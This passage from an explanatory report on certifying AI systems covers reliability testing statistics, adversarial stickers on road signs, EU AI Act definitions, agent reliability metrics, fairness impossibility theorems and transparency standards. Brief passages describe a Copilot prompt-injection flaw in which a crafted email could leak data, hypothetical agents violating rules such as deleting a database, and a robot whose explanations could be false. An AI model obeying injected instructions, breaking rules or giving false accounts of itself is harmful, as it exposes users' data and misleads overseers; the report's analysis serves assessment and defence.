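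The 2019 Fraunhofer white paper by Cremers and colleagues assigns an attack to the reliability audit or the security audit depending on which part of the system deals with it. The reliability audit covers attacks that the AI component, meaning the trained model and its immediate processing, handles itself. To the extent that the component cannot handle an attack, the surrounding application must respond, and the security audit applies. For example, if a car's model reads a stop sign correctly despite a sticker on it, that counts towards reliability. If the model misreads the sign but the car checks the output against a map and stops anyway, that counts towards security.

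The rule helps a certifier divide the work. Testing a model against adversarial examples requires access to the model and knowledge of machine learning, while testing fallbacks and access controls requires ordinary security engineering. Few people are good at both. The rule also requires the surrounding system to handle whatever the model cannot, so certifiers need not assume that the model will resist every attack.

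But the rule sorts attacks by how a product responds, which the certifier may not know until the tests are over. If a supplier retrains its model to resist a certain sticker, that attack moves from the security audit to the reliability audit. Two sign-reading systems could resist the same attack equally well but get credit for it under different headings, so a buyer could not compare them heading by heading.

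Partial defences are harder still to assess. Suppose the model resists 60 per cent of stickers and the map check catches half of the rest. One in five attacks still succeeds, but neither auditor is responsible for calculating that figure. A certifier could keep both kinds of specialist and avoid most of these problems by testing the complete vehicle against a single list of attacks and having each specialist report which layer stopped which attack.

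Classifying by intention also has a problem. A band's advertising sticker on a road sign might accidentally confuse the software and affect the car in the same way as an attack. Intention still matters to a tester, because accidental stickers are a sample of what people happen to put on signs, whereas an attacker tries many patterns and uses the worst one.

### What a run without failures proves

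Sampling matters because the usual way to demonstrate reliability is to run many trials and count the failures. Let *p* be the probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still plausible, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

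The result is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a run without failures would happen less than one time in twenty. To show that a detector misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester then needs roughly 47,000 encounters in all.

Such a test can also fail good products. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 100,000 is ten times better than the requirement, but it has only about a 74 per cent chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss. A tester who wants to fail fewer good detectors must run a longer test that allows a few misses.

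Testing alone cannot practically show that the most serious failures are rare enough. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a figure cited in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Showing this by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without such an error, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying continuously.

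Delseny and colleagues explain how aviation avoids the problem. Engineers measure the failure rates of individual parts, which fail often enough for the failures to be counted, and calculate the rate for the whole aircraft from assumptions about how failures spread. They make the analysis deliberately pessimistic and revise it after accidents. This method is hard to apply inside a neural network, which has no parts with known failure rates.

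The formula also requires independent trials, but successive video frames are not independent. At 30 frames a second, a camera collects 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, and they may all show the same street.

Field records have a similar problem. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when test cars from four companies in California dropped out of autonomous mode. If these events were independent and their rate per mile changed only smoothly, the monthly counts would have a predictable variance. The actual variance was about twice that for Waymo and about three times for Pony AI. Waymo's cars had seemed to be improving slightly, but after Pan and colleagues widened the margin of error to account for the extra variance, they could no longer distinguish the trend from no change.

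#### When conditions change

Even perfect trials support a claim only about the mix of conditions in which they were run. The detector that is weak on dark, wet roads has an overall rate of one miss in 20,000 encounters. If the city moves its shuttles to a night service on which half of all encounters are dark and wet, the rate becomes one in 400, even though the software is the same and the earlier test was correct about the daytime service.

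Random testing may not reveal the weakness beforehand. Among 30,000 random encounters, about 300 would be dark and wet, and the detector would have about a 22 per cent chance of missing none of those. Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, which concentrates trials where failures are likely or severe. In 3,000 encounters on dark, wet roads, the tester should expect about fifteen misses. To calculate a miss rate for the whole service, though, the tester must know how often such roads occur in use, and that estimate may go out of date.

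Changes to the system cause the same problem. If a developer fixes a fault after 20,000 trials, strictly speaking the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested different software. Pan and colleagues likewise say that when a prompt, a tool or a document collection changes, somebody must record the change and retest whatever it affects. Retesting only the affected parts takes less work, but the testers have to know which parts those are.

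#### When an attacker chooses the inputs

An adversary invalidates the calculation more completely. Suppose one printed pattern in a billion makes sign-reading software ignore a stop sign. A tester who tries 30,000 random patterns will almost certainly find no failures and will report, correctly, that fewer than one random pattern in 10,000 fools the software. An attacker with a search program needs to find only one such pattern and can then put it on every stop sign in town. The failure rate in use would then depend on how many signs the attacker reaches, which random trials cannot estimate.

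A security test therefore has to describe an attacker. The result might be that a team with full access to the model and two weeks of computing time failed to hide a stop sign from it with any sticker smaller than a hand. This is useful evidence but not a probability, and a better search method published the following month could overturn it.

Mathematical proof is an alternative to testing for some properties. Delseny and colleagues describe formal methods, which try to show that a model meets its specification for every input in a defined set, without running the model on each one. The set may leave out inputs that matter. For example, a proof that faint changes to an image never alter the model's answer would not cover a sticker, which changes a small area a great deal.

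A common safeguard may also fail under attack. Designers often make a vehicle slow down when its model is unsure, but Delseny and colleagues point out that adversarial examples can produce wrong answers with high confidence. A detector whose confidence matches its accuracy on ordinary streets may therefore give no warning under attack.

### How standards, the AI Act and work on agents draw the lines

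According to Tamponi and colleagues, ISO/IEC's technical report on neural networks defines robustness very broadly, as keeping up performance under any circumstances. No product could meet that definition literally, so an assessor must choose which circumstances count. ISO/IEC 25059, the software quality standard from the previous section, lists some threats to robustness, including adversarial data, biased data, invalid data and environmental conditions. Under that standard, an error caused by a sticker is therefore a robustness problem regardless of who made the sticker or why.

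In the AI Act, robustness covers resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, while adversarial examples fall under cybersecurity, together with poisoned training data and breaches of confidentiality (European Commission, *Article 15*). *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), which breaks the Act's articles into single requirements, also traces adversarial input to the cybersecurity paragraph.

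Reliability and safety are not in the title of Article 15. Its closest requirement to reliability is that systems "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle", and the duty to reduce risks to safety is in Article 9. A provider could therefore meet Article 15 with the detector that is weak on dark, wet roads and still breach Article 9.

Commentators on the Act do not all keep to its wording:

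- *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial robustness, so that "robustness" covers deliberate attacks as well as accidents.
- *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), in its discussion of misuse, uses "robustness" for resistance to people who deliberately try to get round a system's safeguards. It deals with the non-adversarial kind separately.
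- *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes an assessment method in which reliable operation, resistance to manipulation and safe recovery from failure share the heading "technical robustness and safety".

Any of these could serve as a working vocabulary, but if a provider passes a "robustness" test under one definition and the customer assumes another, the customer may misunderstand what the system was tested for.

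Some writers arrange these terms in a hierarchy, but they disagree about whether safety or reliability belongs at the top. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a proposal to the Council of Europe, makes safety the goal and puts accuracy, reliability, robustness and security beneath it. Rabanser and colleagues instead make safety one of four dimensions of reliability, beside consistency, robustness and predictability. The first order makes sense for someone who wants to prevent harm and sees reliability as a means to do so. Someone who studies failures has reason to prefer the second, since the severity of a failure is one more thing to measure.

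| Source | Where the sticker attack belongs | What "safety" covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cremers and colleagues | Reliability if the AI component copes, otherwise security | Dangers arising from the application; part of the security audit |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Robustness | A separate characteristic in the draft second edition |
| AI Act | Cybersecurity, under Article 15 | Risks managed under Article 9 |
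| Leslie and colleagues | Somewhere under safety | The overall goal |
| Pan and colleagues | Reliability, since the stated conditions include adversarial ones | How often violations occur and how severe they are; part of reliability |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Outside the study's scope | How often violations occur and how severe they are; part of reliability |

Prompt injection is the counterpart of the sticker for AI agents. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since repaired, that could let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Pan and colleagues would call this a reliability failure, but an agent with the same flaw could do well on the measurements of Rabanser and colleagues, which leave out adversarial attacks. A certificate that calls an agent "reliable" should therefore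 state whether the agent was tested against such attacks.

The boundary is hard to maintain even within a single study. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks, but one rule in their customer service test requires the agent to resist attempts to get around company policy. Such attempts can be mild attacks, as when a customer argues for a refund that the policy forbids.

The same study shows how much an agent's reliability can differ from its accuracy. To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times, compute (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and average the results over all tasks. Of two agents with 60 per cent accuracy, one that always solves the same six tasks out of ten scores 1, while one that solves every task in three runs out of five scores 0.04. The consistent agent is easier to use safely because its owner can learn which tasks not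 to give it. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues tested fifteen models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service. Overall reliability improved only a little over that period, while accuracy rose much more. Most models still performed well when the researchers made software tools fail or changed data formats, but some did noticeably worse when instructions were reworded. The study used only two benchmarks, one with just 26 usable tasks, so the results may not apply to other tasks.

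Until models are perfectly accurate, two agents with equal accuracy can differ a great deal in how predictably they fail. One objection is that reliability will improve without separate effort as models improve, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but argue that models remain far from it on realistic tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations, then subtracting the result from 1. Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1 per cent of tasks therefore scores 0.99, as does an agent that commits a minor one in 4 per cent. Few customers would consider the two equally safe if the serious violation were deleting a database. The researchers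 treat safety as a hard constraint and keep it out of the overall average because good results elsewhere could hide a rare disaster. But a certifier who applied that constraint only to the combined safety score would still pass both agents or fail both. Separate limits for serious and minor violations would let the certifier distinguish between them.

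## Fairness

Fraunhofer's team based its fairness requirement on the principle of equal treatment, which does not specify which cases count as alike. According to Cremers and colleagues, the remaining work is first to identify the groups that the system must not discriminate against, and then to choose a definition of fairness and quantify it. These groups are often social minorities but can also be companies, for example when software sets prices on a digital marketplace.

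Choosing the definition of fairness is the harder step. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers proposed several definitions for educational and employment tests and showed that a test could not satisfy all of them at once (Matsui Smola and Smola, *The Pokémon Theorem*, 2026).

### The main measures

Suppose a tool makes a yes-or-no decision about each person, such as whether to invite an applicant to an interview or refer a patient for further tests. Let *A* be the person's group, *a* or *b*. Let *Ŷ* = 1 if the tool selects the person, and *Y* = 1 if the person really is qualified or ill. Then P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*) is the probability that the tool selects someone from group *a*.

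- Equal selection rates, also called statistical or demographic parity: the tool selects the same share of each group. P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *b*).
- Equal error rates, also called equalised odds: the tool wrongly selects the same share of unqualified or healthy people in each group (the false positive rate), and misses the same share of qualified or ill people (the false negative rate). P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *b*), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.
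- Equal predictive value, also called predictive parity: of the people the tool selects, the same share in each group really is qualified or ill. P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *A* = *a*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *A* = *b*).
- Individual fairness: similar people get similar results. |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *x*′), where *f* is the tool's score and *d* measures how much two people differ in ways that matter for the decision.

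Many tools produce a score instead of a yes or no. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines such a score as calibrated if people with the same score have the same probability of the outcome, whichever group they belong to. With a calibrated score, if 30 per cent of the men who score 3 are ill, then 30 per cent of the women who score 3 are ill too.

To check any of the first three measures, an assessor has to know each person's group, which can conflict with data protection. These measures can also miss unfairness within a group. An employer could equalise selection rates by interviewing the best men and picking women at random, which would be unfair to the best women. Individual fairness rules this out, but somebody has to define *d*. If two applicants have the same skills but one of them spent three years raising children, whoever defines *d* must decide whether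 the gap makes them different, and this cannot be determined from data.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people each. In group *a*, 500 people are qualified, a base rate of 50 per cent. In group *b*, 200 are qualified, a base rate of 20 per cent. In both groups, the tool selects 80 per cent of the qualified people (its sensitivity, which the previous section called recall), and 80 per cent of the people it selects are qualified (its predictive value, or precision).

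| | Group *a* | Group *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 160 |
| Selected in total | 500 | 200 |
| Selected but unqualified | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified in total | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The tool has the same predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, but an unqualified person in group *a* is four times as likely to be selected as one in group *b*. Raising the false positive rate in group *b* to 20 per cent would mean selecting 160 unqualified people from that group, and the predictive value for the group would fall to 50 per cent.

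A general identity explains the conflict. Let *p* be a group's base rate, PPV the predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of *N* people, the tool correctly selects *pN*(1 − FNR). For each correct selection it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong selections by the (1 − *p*)*N* unqualified people gives the equation that Chouldechova published:

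FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a tool has the same positive predictive value and false negative rate in two groups, but the proportion of qualified people differs between them, its false positive rate must differ too. The exceptions are a tool that never selects an unqualified person and one that never selects a qualified person.

Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, software that gives US courts a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the tool had equal predictive value for both groups. Chouldechova examined data on 6,150 defendants and found that both claims were correct. In these data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per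 cent of white defendants reoffended, so equal predictive value made unequal error rates unavoidable.

The base rates in the identity may be wrong, because records of reoffending usually show arrests rather than offences. If police arrest black offenders more readily than white ones, part of the 12-point gap reflects policing, and a tool that fits the records perfectly will reproduce that part.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a risk score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if both groups have the same base rate or prediction is perfect. The conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores for qualified people across the two groups, and equal average scores for unqualified people across the two groups.

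If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate *p*, the share of its members who are qualified. Let *u* be the average score of qualified people and *v* that of unqualified people, so that *p* = *pu* + (1 − *p*)*v*. If *u* and *v* are the same in two groups with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the equation must hold for both values of *p*. The only solution is *u* = 1 and *v* = 0, which is a perfect score. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the result also applies to scores that people assign.

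### The argument that nobody can certify fairness

These results suggest an argument against certifying fairness at all:

1. Assessors can certify fairness consistently only if they have a measurable criterion for it.
2. Equal error rates and equal predictive value are both reasonable interpretations of equal treatment.
3. When base rates differ, no realistic tool satisfies both.
4. A tool that violates a reasonable interpretation of equal treatment is unfair to somebody.
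5. Therefore, when base rates differ, every certificate of fairness is false.

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist of group measures can certify fairness, even when base rates are equal. Each measure compares an average across the two groups, and any finite number of averages can match while the groups still differ in some other way. For example, two groups of applicants may have the same average test score but different shares scoring above 90, because one group's scores are more spread out. A check that compares only the average scores would miss this difference.

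This theorem is less damaging to certification than it sounds, because it counts any difference between the groups' data as a violation of some measure. If the data include height, a typing test violates some measure because men are taller on average. A certificate does not have to rule out such differences. For a yes-or-no decision, an assessor can report each group's base rate, sensitivity and false positive rate, which together determine every measure that depends only on the decision, the outcome and the group. Matsui Smola and Smola also note that a finite checklist can certify a suitably limited class of measures, and that their framework does not cover individual or causal fairness.

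The weakest part of the five-step argument is the claim that violating a reasonable measure is always unfair to somebody. A medical test that refers more people from the group with more disease violates equal selection rates, but nobody has grounds to complain. The argument succeeds against a certificate that calls a tool "fair" without qualification, but not against one that reports a specific result, such as a difference in sensitivity of at most three percentage points between men and women.

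### Choosing the measure by the harm at stake

A certifier could answer the argument by requiring only the fairness measure that matches the harm a tool can do. Matsui Smola and Smola suggest that a hiring tool may need equal selection rates above all, while a tool for the criminal courts may above all need equal error rates. Chouldechova also considers equal selection rates suitable for employment, where law or policy may call for them.

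In hiring, however, there is more than one kind of harm. Rejecting qualified applicants harms them, which is a reason to equalise false negative rates. A group also loses out if employers rarely interview its members, and this is a reason to equalise selection rates. With the numbers above, if the tool selected 350 people from each group, at least 150 of those from group *b* would be unqualified.

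An employer would object to that if the count of 200 qualified people is right. But "qualified" often means similar to employees whom past managers rated highly. If those managers undervalued people from group *b*, the true number is higher, and equal selection rates may be the better choice. An assessor may not be able to settle this, because employers seldom learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so the assessor can count selection rates but has to estimate false negative rates.

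Medical screening suits this approach better. The main harm is a missed illness, and a trial can measure sensitivity if it also examines the people the tool cleared. Equal selection rates would be a poor goal for a disease that is more common in one group, because equalizing them would mean missing ill people or referring healthy ones.

A developer can meet a requirement for equal sensitivity by making a tool worse for one group. Suppose a tool finds 90 per cent of ill people in group *a* and 80 per cent in group *b*. The developer could equalise the figures by lowering sensitivity for group *a* to 80 per cent. If 500 people in that group were ill, the tool would miss 50 more of them and help nobody in group *b*. A certifier can prevent this by setting a minimum sensitivity and a maximum false positive rate that the tool must meet for each group.

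### Certifying the reasons for the choice

A certifier could instead examine how the provider chose its measure. Bell, Bynum and colleagues say in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that researchers and practitioners need to choose measures in conversation with the people a system affects. Corrêa and Mönig also focus on what the provider does, and they set no pass mark. Their four fairness requirements are to analyse bias, disclose it, reduce it and, in high-risk uses, have people moderate the results.

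A vendor of a hiring tool could easily abuse this approach by calculating every measure, finding that its tool does well on predictive value, and then writing a persuasive case for that measure. A competitor could do the same for error rates, and both would get certificates. Certifiers could make this harder by having vendors register their choice of measure before testing, consult applicants as well as employers, and publish their results on the measures they rejected.

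In medical screening, outside evidence limits which measures a provider can plausibly defend. If early treatment saves lives and the follow-up test is only a blood sample, a provider would struggle to justify a tool that misses many cases in order to avoid false alarms. But good reasons for choosing a measure don't show that the tool meets it, so certification still requires testing the tool against that measure.

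### Accepting approximate equality

The conflict is also less severe if the measures need only be roughly equal. Bell and colleagues allowed differences of up to five percentage points in false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value. They found many combinations that met all three limits when base rates differed by less than about 20 points. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, developed a method that adjusts a trained model's outputs to keep violations of three incompatible measures small, with little loss of performance. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) concludes that inconsistent measures need not prevent developers from building responsible systems.

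Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that satisfying even approximate versions of their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The findings are compatible because that theorem describes what happens as the tolerance approaches zero, and five points is fairly large.

A hiring tool may well pass a fairness test. If 30 per cent of male applicants and 25 per cent of female applicants are qualified, and the tool has a sensitivity and positive predictive value of 0.8 for both groups, its false positive rates are 8.6 per cent for men and 6.7 per cent for women.

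All three measures can be much harder to satisfy together in medical screening. Bell and colleagues analysed data on diabetes from a hospital in Bangladesh, where 90.1 per cent of the women, 44.8 per cent of the men and 61.5 per cent of patients overall had the outcome. Assuming that 30 per cent of selections were wrong, they could satisfy all three measures only when the tool selected between 5 and 10 per cent of patients. Such a tool would miss at least 88 per cent of cases, which makes it useless for screening.

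A gap of under 20 points does not guarantee a solution either. In Ukrainian exam data, one outcome occurred in 4.3 per cent of female students and 10.7 per cent of male students, and Bell and colleagues found no solution, probably because both rates were so low. Their experiments also used the true outcomes to look for a suitable set of people, so a solution shows that such a set existed, but not that a tool could have found it from the information available beforehand. Combining characteristics can make the task harder, because if an assessor divides people by both race and sex, the largest gap between any two of the resulting groups is at least as large as the gap between black and white people overall.

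A certifier also has to decide whether the tolerance applies to differences or to ratios. If the predictive value in the worked example rose to 0.93 in both groups, the false positive rates would fall to about 6.0 and 1.5 per cent. The difference would be within five points, but an unqualified person in group *a* would still be four times as likely to be selected as one in the other group.

Matsui Smola and Smola show how to check whether a tolerance is achievable. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate must be at least the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between sensitivity and false positive rate in either group. If base rates differ by 30 points and sensitivity exceeds the false positive rate by 60 points, the total is at least 18 points. A scheme that allowed gaps of only five points in selection rate, sensitivity and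 false positive rate would reject every tool that predicts this well.

### How discrimination law differs from a measurement

A fairness measure gives the size of a difference between groups, but under discrimination law the reason for the difference also matters. EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex, from indirect discrimination, which means putting a group at a disadvantage through an apparently neutral rule without adequate justification. For example, a minimum height for job applicants excludes more women than men. An employer might be able to justify it for a few jobs but not for office work, even though the statistical gap could be the same.

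Meeting a fairness measure can create a legal problem. Matsui Smola and Smola use a separate cut-off score for each group to find the best trade-off between fairness and prediction. In hiring, two applicants with the same score could then get different decisions because of their sex, which may itself be direct discrimination. In medicine, however, separate cut-offs for men and women often have a clinical justification.

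Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, and that a tool may meet a statistical criterion and still do disproportionate harm, depending on how people use it. A certifier therefore cannot infer from a good score that a tool is lawful.

The AI Act does not choose a measure of fairness. *It's complicated* (2025), which maps fairness-related terms in the Act, finds bias mentioned in the requirements for high-risk systems on data governance, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The word has more than one meaning in these requirements, and under human oversight it refers to automation bias, people's tendency to favour a system's suggestions over other information even when that information is correct. A system could cause a lot of automation bias without disadvantaging any particular group.

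### What the standards on bias require

Standards organisations have written several documents about bias, most of which describe methods:

- CEN/CENELEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023), the European adoption of an ISO/IEC technical report, describes ways to measure and assess bias.
- ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) describes ways to reduce it throughout a system's life. In the final draft, ISO/IEC called the techniques "agnostic of context" and placed acceptance criteria at the inception stage, before design.
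- IEEE (2024) published IEEE 7003, which covers processes such as choosing validation data and communicating the limits within which an algorithm has been validated.
- A European draft, prEN 18283, contains concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) dates the current draft to November 2026.

*Standardised bias?* notes that the ISO-based documents are technical recommendations or specifications, not full standards. The European draft on bias could carry more weight. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), it covers bias testing and fairness metrics, and the draft standard on risk management refers to it normatively. Providers who follow the risk management standard would therefore also have to apply the relevant parts of the bias standard.

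None of the four published scopes includes a numerical limit. The European one covers bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". This gives an assessor something definite to check, but it also gives considerable influence to the companies that make and use the system. Applicants and patients may want protection from a bias that neither company has listed.

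ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, does not directly address fairness, according to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025). The same paper describes a more specific procedure from India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre. The procedure begins with a questionnaire about the risk of bias, then sets thresholds for identifying unfair bias, which developers can use as benchmarks in testing.

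The best-known fairness threshold is the 80 per cent rule, under which the selection rate for one group should be at least 80 per cent of the rate for the other. It comes from US employment regulation, and Corrêa and Mönig mention it only as a heuristic. The tool in the worked example fails because its selection rates are 20 and 50 per cent, a ratio of 40 per cent. A medical test that referred every ill person and no healthy ones would fail by the same margin if 20 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other were ill. The rule may help people ask useful questions about a hiring tool, but it makes no sense as a pass mark for medical screening.

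### Testing language models

Most of these measures require a decision and an outcome to compare it with. A general-purpose language model writes text for many purposes, often with no single right answer, so testers have no error rates to compare unless they pick a task. The ISO/IEC specification covers only the prediction of categories (classification) and numbers (regression).

Testers can change the words that indicate a person's group and compare the outputs. Corrêa and Mönig give the example of an image generator that depicts a man working in a hospital when asked for "a working man" but a waiter when asked for "a working black man".

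*From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for a chatbot that interviews job seekers and turns their answers into a list of skills. The tester replaces gendered pronouns and stereotyped job words in the transcripts and checks whether the list changes. The paper also proposes auditing historical data for skewed patterns, such as records that assign "cleaning" mostly to women and "electrical engineering" mostly to men. Finally, it recommends checking whether comparable candidates get comparable follow-up questions, because a model may credit confident speakers with more skills than cautious ones or people writing in a second language.

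Forster and colleagues propose a framework that separates problems someone must correct before the process continues from smaller ones that the system only logs. When the platform later recommends jobs, a fairness measure that crosses a preset threshold triggers another run with different settings. Nobody has yet tested the framework, and Forster and colleagues say it is not formal certification.

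Swapping words is also a narrow test. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes counterfactual fairness, a causal definition under which a decision must be the same as it would have been if the person had belonged to another group. A woman who had been born a man might have had different jobs, hobbies and career breaks, and replacing "she" with "he" changes none of these. A model could pass the swap test and still mark women down for career breaks.

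Random variation also makes bias harder to detect. If running the same transcript twice changes the list of skills 5 per cent of the time, a swap that changes it 6 per cent of the time is weak evidence of bias unless the sample is large. A good result for job interviews is little evidence that the same model is fair in tutoring or medical advice, so the certificate would have to name the application the assessor tested.

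## Transparency and data protection

Transparency requires that certain people can get information about an AI system, while data protection limits what the system and its operators may learn, keep and reveal about people. To check either property, an assessor has to find out what information is involved and who receives it.

### What people call transparency

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide on loans, and a chatbot collects the applications. The word "transparent" could refer to any of these:

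- notice to applicants that they are dealing with AI;
- instructions for use, which tell the bank's staff what the system is for and when not to rely on it;
- documentation and logs, which record how the developer built and tested the system and what it did on a given day;
- traceability of results, which lets someone follow a particular refusal back to the data and model version behind it, and ideally reproduce it;
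- an explanation of the model's inner workings, meaning how it turns an application into a score.

A system can have some of these without the others. The bank could tell every applicant about the AI but keep no logs. It could keep perfect logs, rerun a refused application and get the same score, and still not know why the model produced it.

EU law also treats them differently. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The article took effect on 2 August 2026, while penalties for high-risk systems remain on hold, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* The bank's chatbot must therefore already identify itself as an AI, but the duties to supply instructions and logs for the credit scoring behind it will not apply until December 2027.

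Cremers and colleagues require only that experts be able to trace and explain how an application behaves in general, not that they be able to predict every output. An application that affects other people's rights must normally be traceable, but its maker must publish the details only if society's interest in understanding it outweighs the maker's interest in secrecy. Under this rule, the bank's engineers and an inspector might see the whole scoring method, while an applicant sees only the few facts that decided the case.

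### Transparent to whom?

In 2019 IEEE recommended in *Ethically Aligned Design* that autonomous systems have "a high level of transparency", from traceable implementation to intelligible decisions. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, replied that nobody could certify a system on the basis of that recommendation. They were thinking of formal verification, in which engineers translate a requirement into precise statements that software can check. This is hard even for clear rules, and they considered it out of reach for recommendations. A human inspector could still form an opinion, but inspectors might disagree about what counts as "high", and a system might be much more transparent to an engineer than to a customer.

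IEEE was already working on a more precise standard. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft in *IEEE P7001*. It defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a particular group of people. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form that means something to the recipients. There are five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5. Two of the scales, in the shortened version for robots, look like this:

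| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
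| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3. The levels for users are not cumulative, so a designer may offer the simulation without the manual.

At each level the assessor only decides whether the required feature is demonstrably present. Winfield and colleagues apply this test to a fictional talking teddy bear with cameras for eyes. The bear reaches levels 1 and 2 for users because parents get a manual and an online visual guide, and level 1 for the public because it announces itself as a robot when it wakes. It reaches level 2 for each of the three expert groups, assuming the maker adds a data recorder, which an earlier risk assessment found missing.

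The result is a profile with five entries. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so Winfield and colleagues warn that it would be misleading to say only that a system complies. They leave the choice of levels to an ethical risk assessment for each product. For a fictional hospital cleaning robot, they require level 4 for lawyers but only levels 1 and 2 for users, since a machine with few behaviours has little need to answer questions about them.

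This answers much of Fisher and colleagues' objection, because an inspector can check whether a log contains time stamps. IEEE has since published the standard as IEEE 7001-2021, with the same five groups, according to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

The groups fit the loan example less well. If a bank employee operates the scoring software, the employee is the user and the applicant is presumably a member of the public. The draft's levels for the public start with the system identifying itself, then add warnings and information about the data it collects. The "why" function is on the users' scale, so an applicant who is refused a loan might have no claim to an explanation. The assessment catalogue that followed the 2019 Fraunhofer white paper, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), avoids this problem by grouping users with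 "affected persons" and treating experts separately.

Checking that information is present does not show whether it is true, which is a harder problem. A robot with a "why" function could give a false answer every time. Its maker would violate the definition, which requires honesty, but an inspector who only confirmed that the function exists would not notice.

### When an explanation counts as evidence

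Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how the system produced its output, and plausible if it sounds right to the person who receives it. A loan applicant can usually judge only whether an explanation is plausible.

One way to explain a result is to build a second model that estimates which parts of the input decided it. Cremers and colleagues mention an image classifier that appeared to recognise horses until such a method revealed that it was relying on a watermark in the pictures. The explanation was useful because anyone could test it by removing the watermark and checking whether the classifier still found a horse.

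#### Language models explaining themselves

Language models can also explain their own answers in words. To find out how much these explanations are worth, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to give reasons. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide about a similar patient who differed in one or two respects. They made each prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

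(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, the score would be 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent across 7,000 pairs of cases, so every model's explanations raised accuracy.

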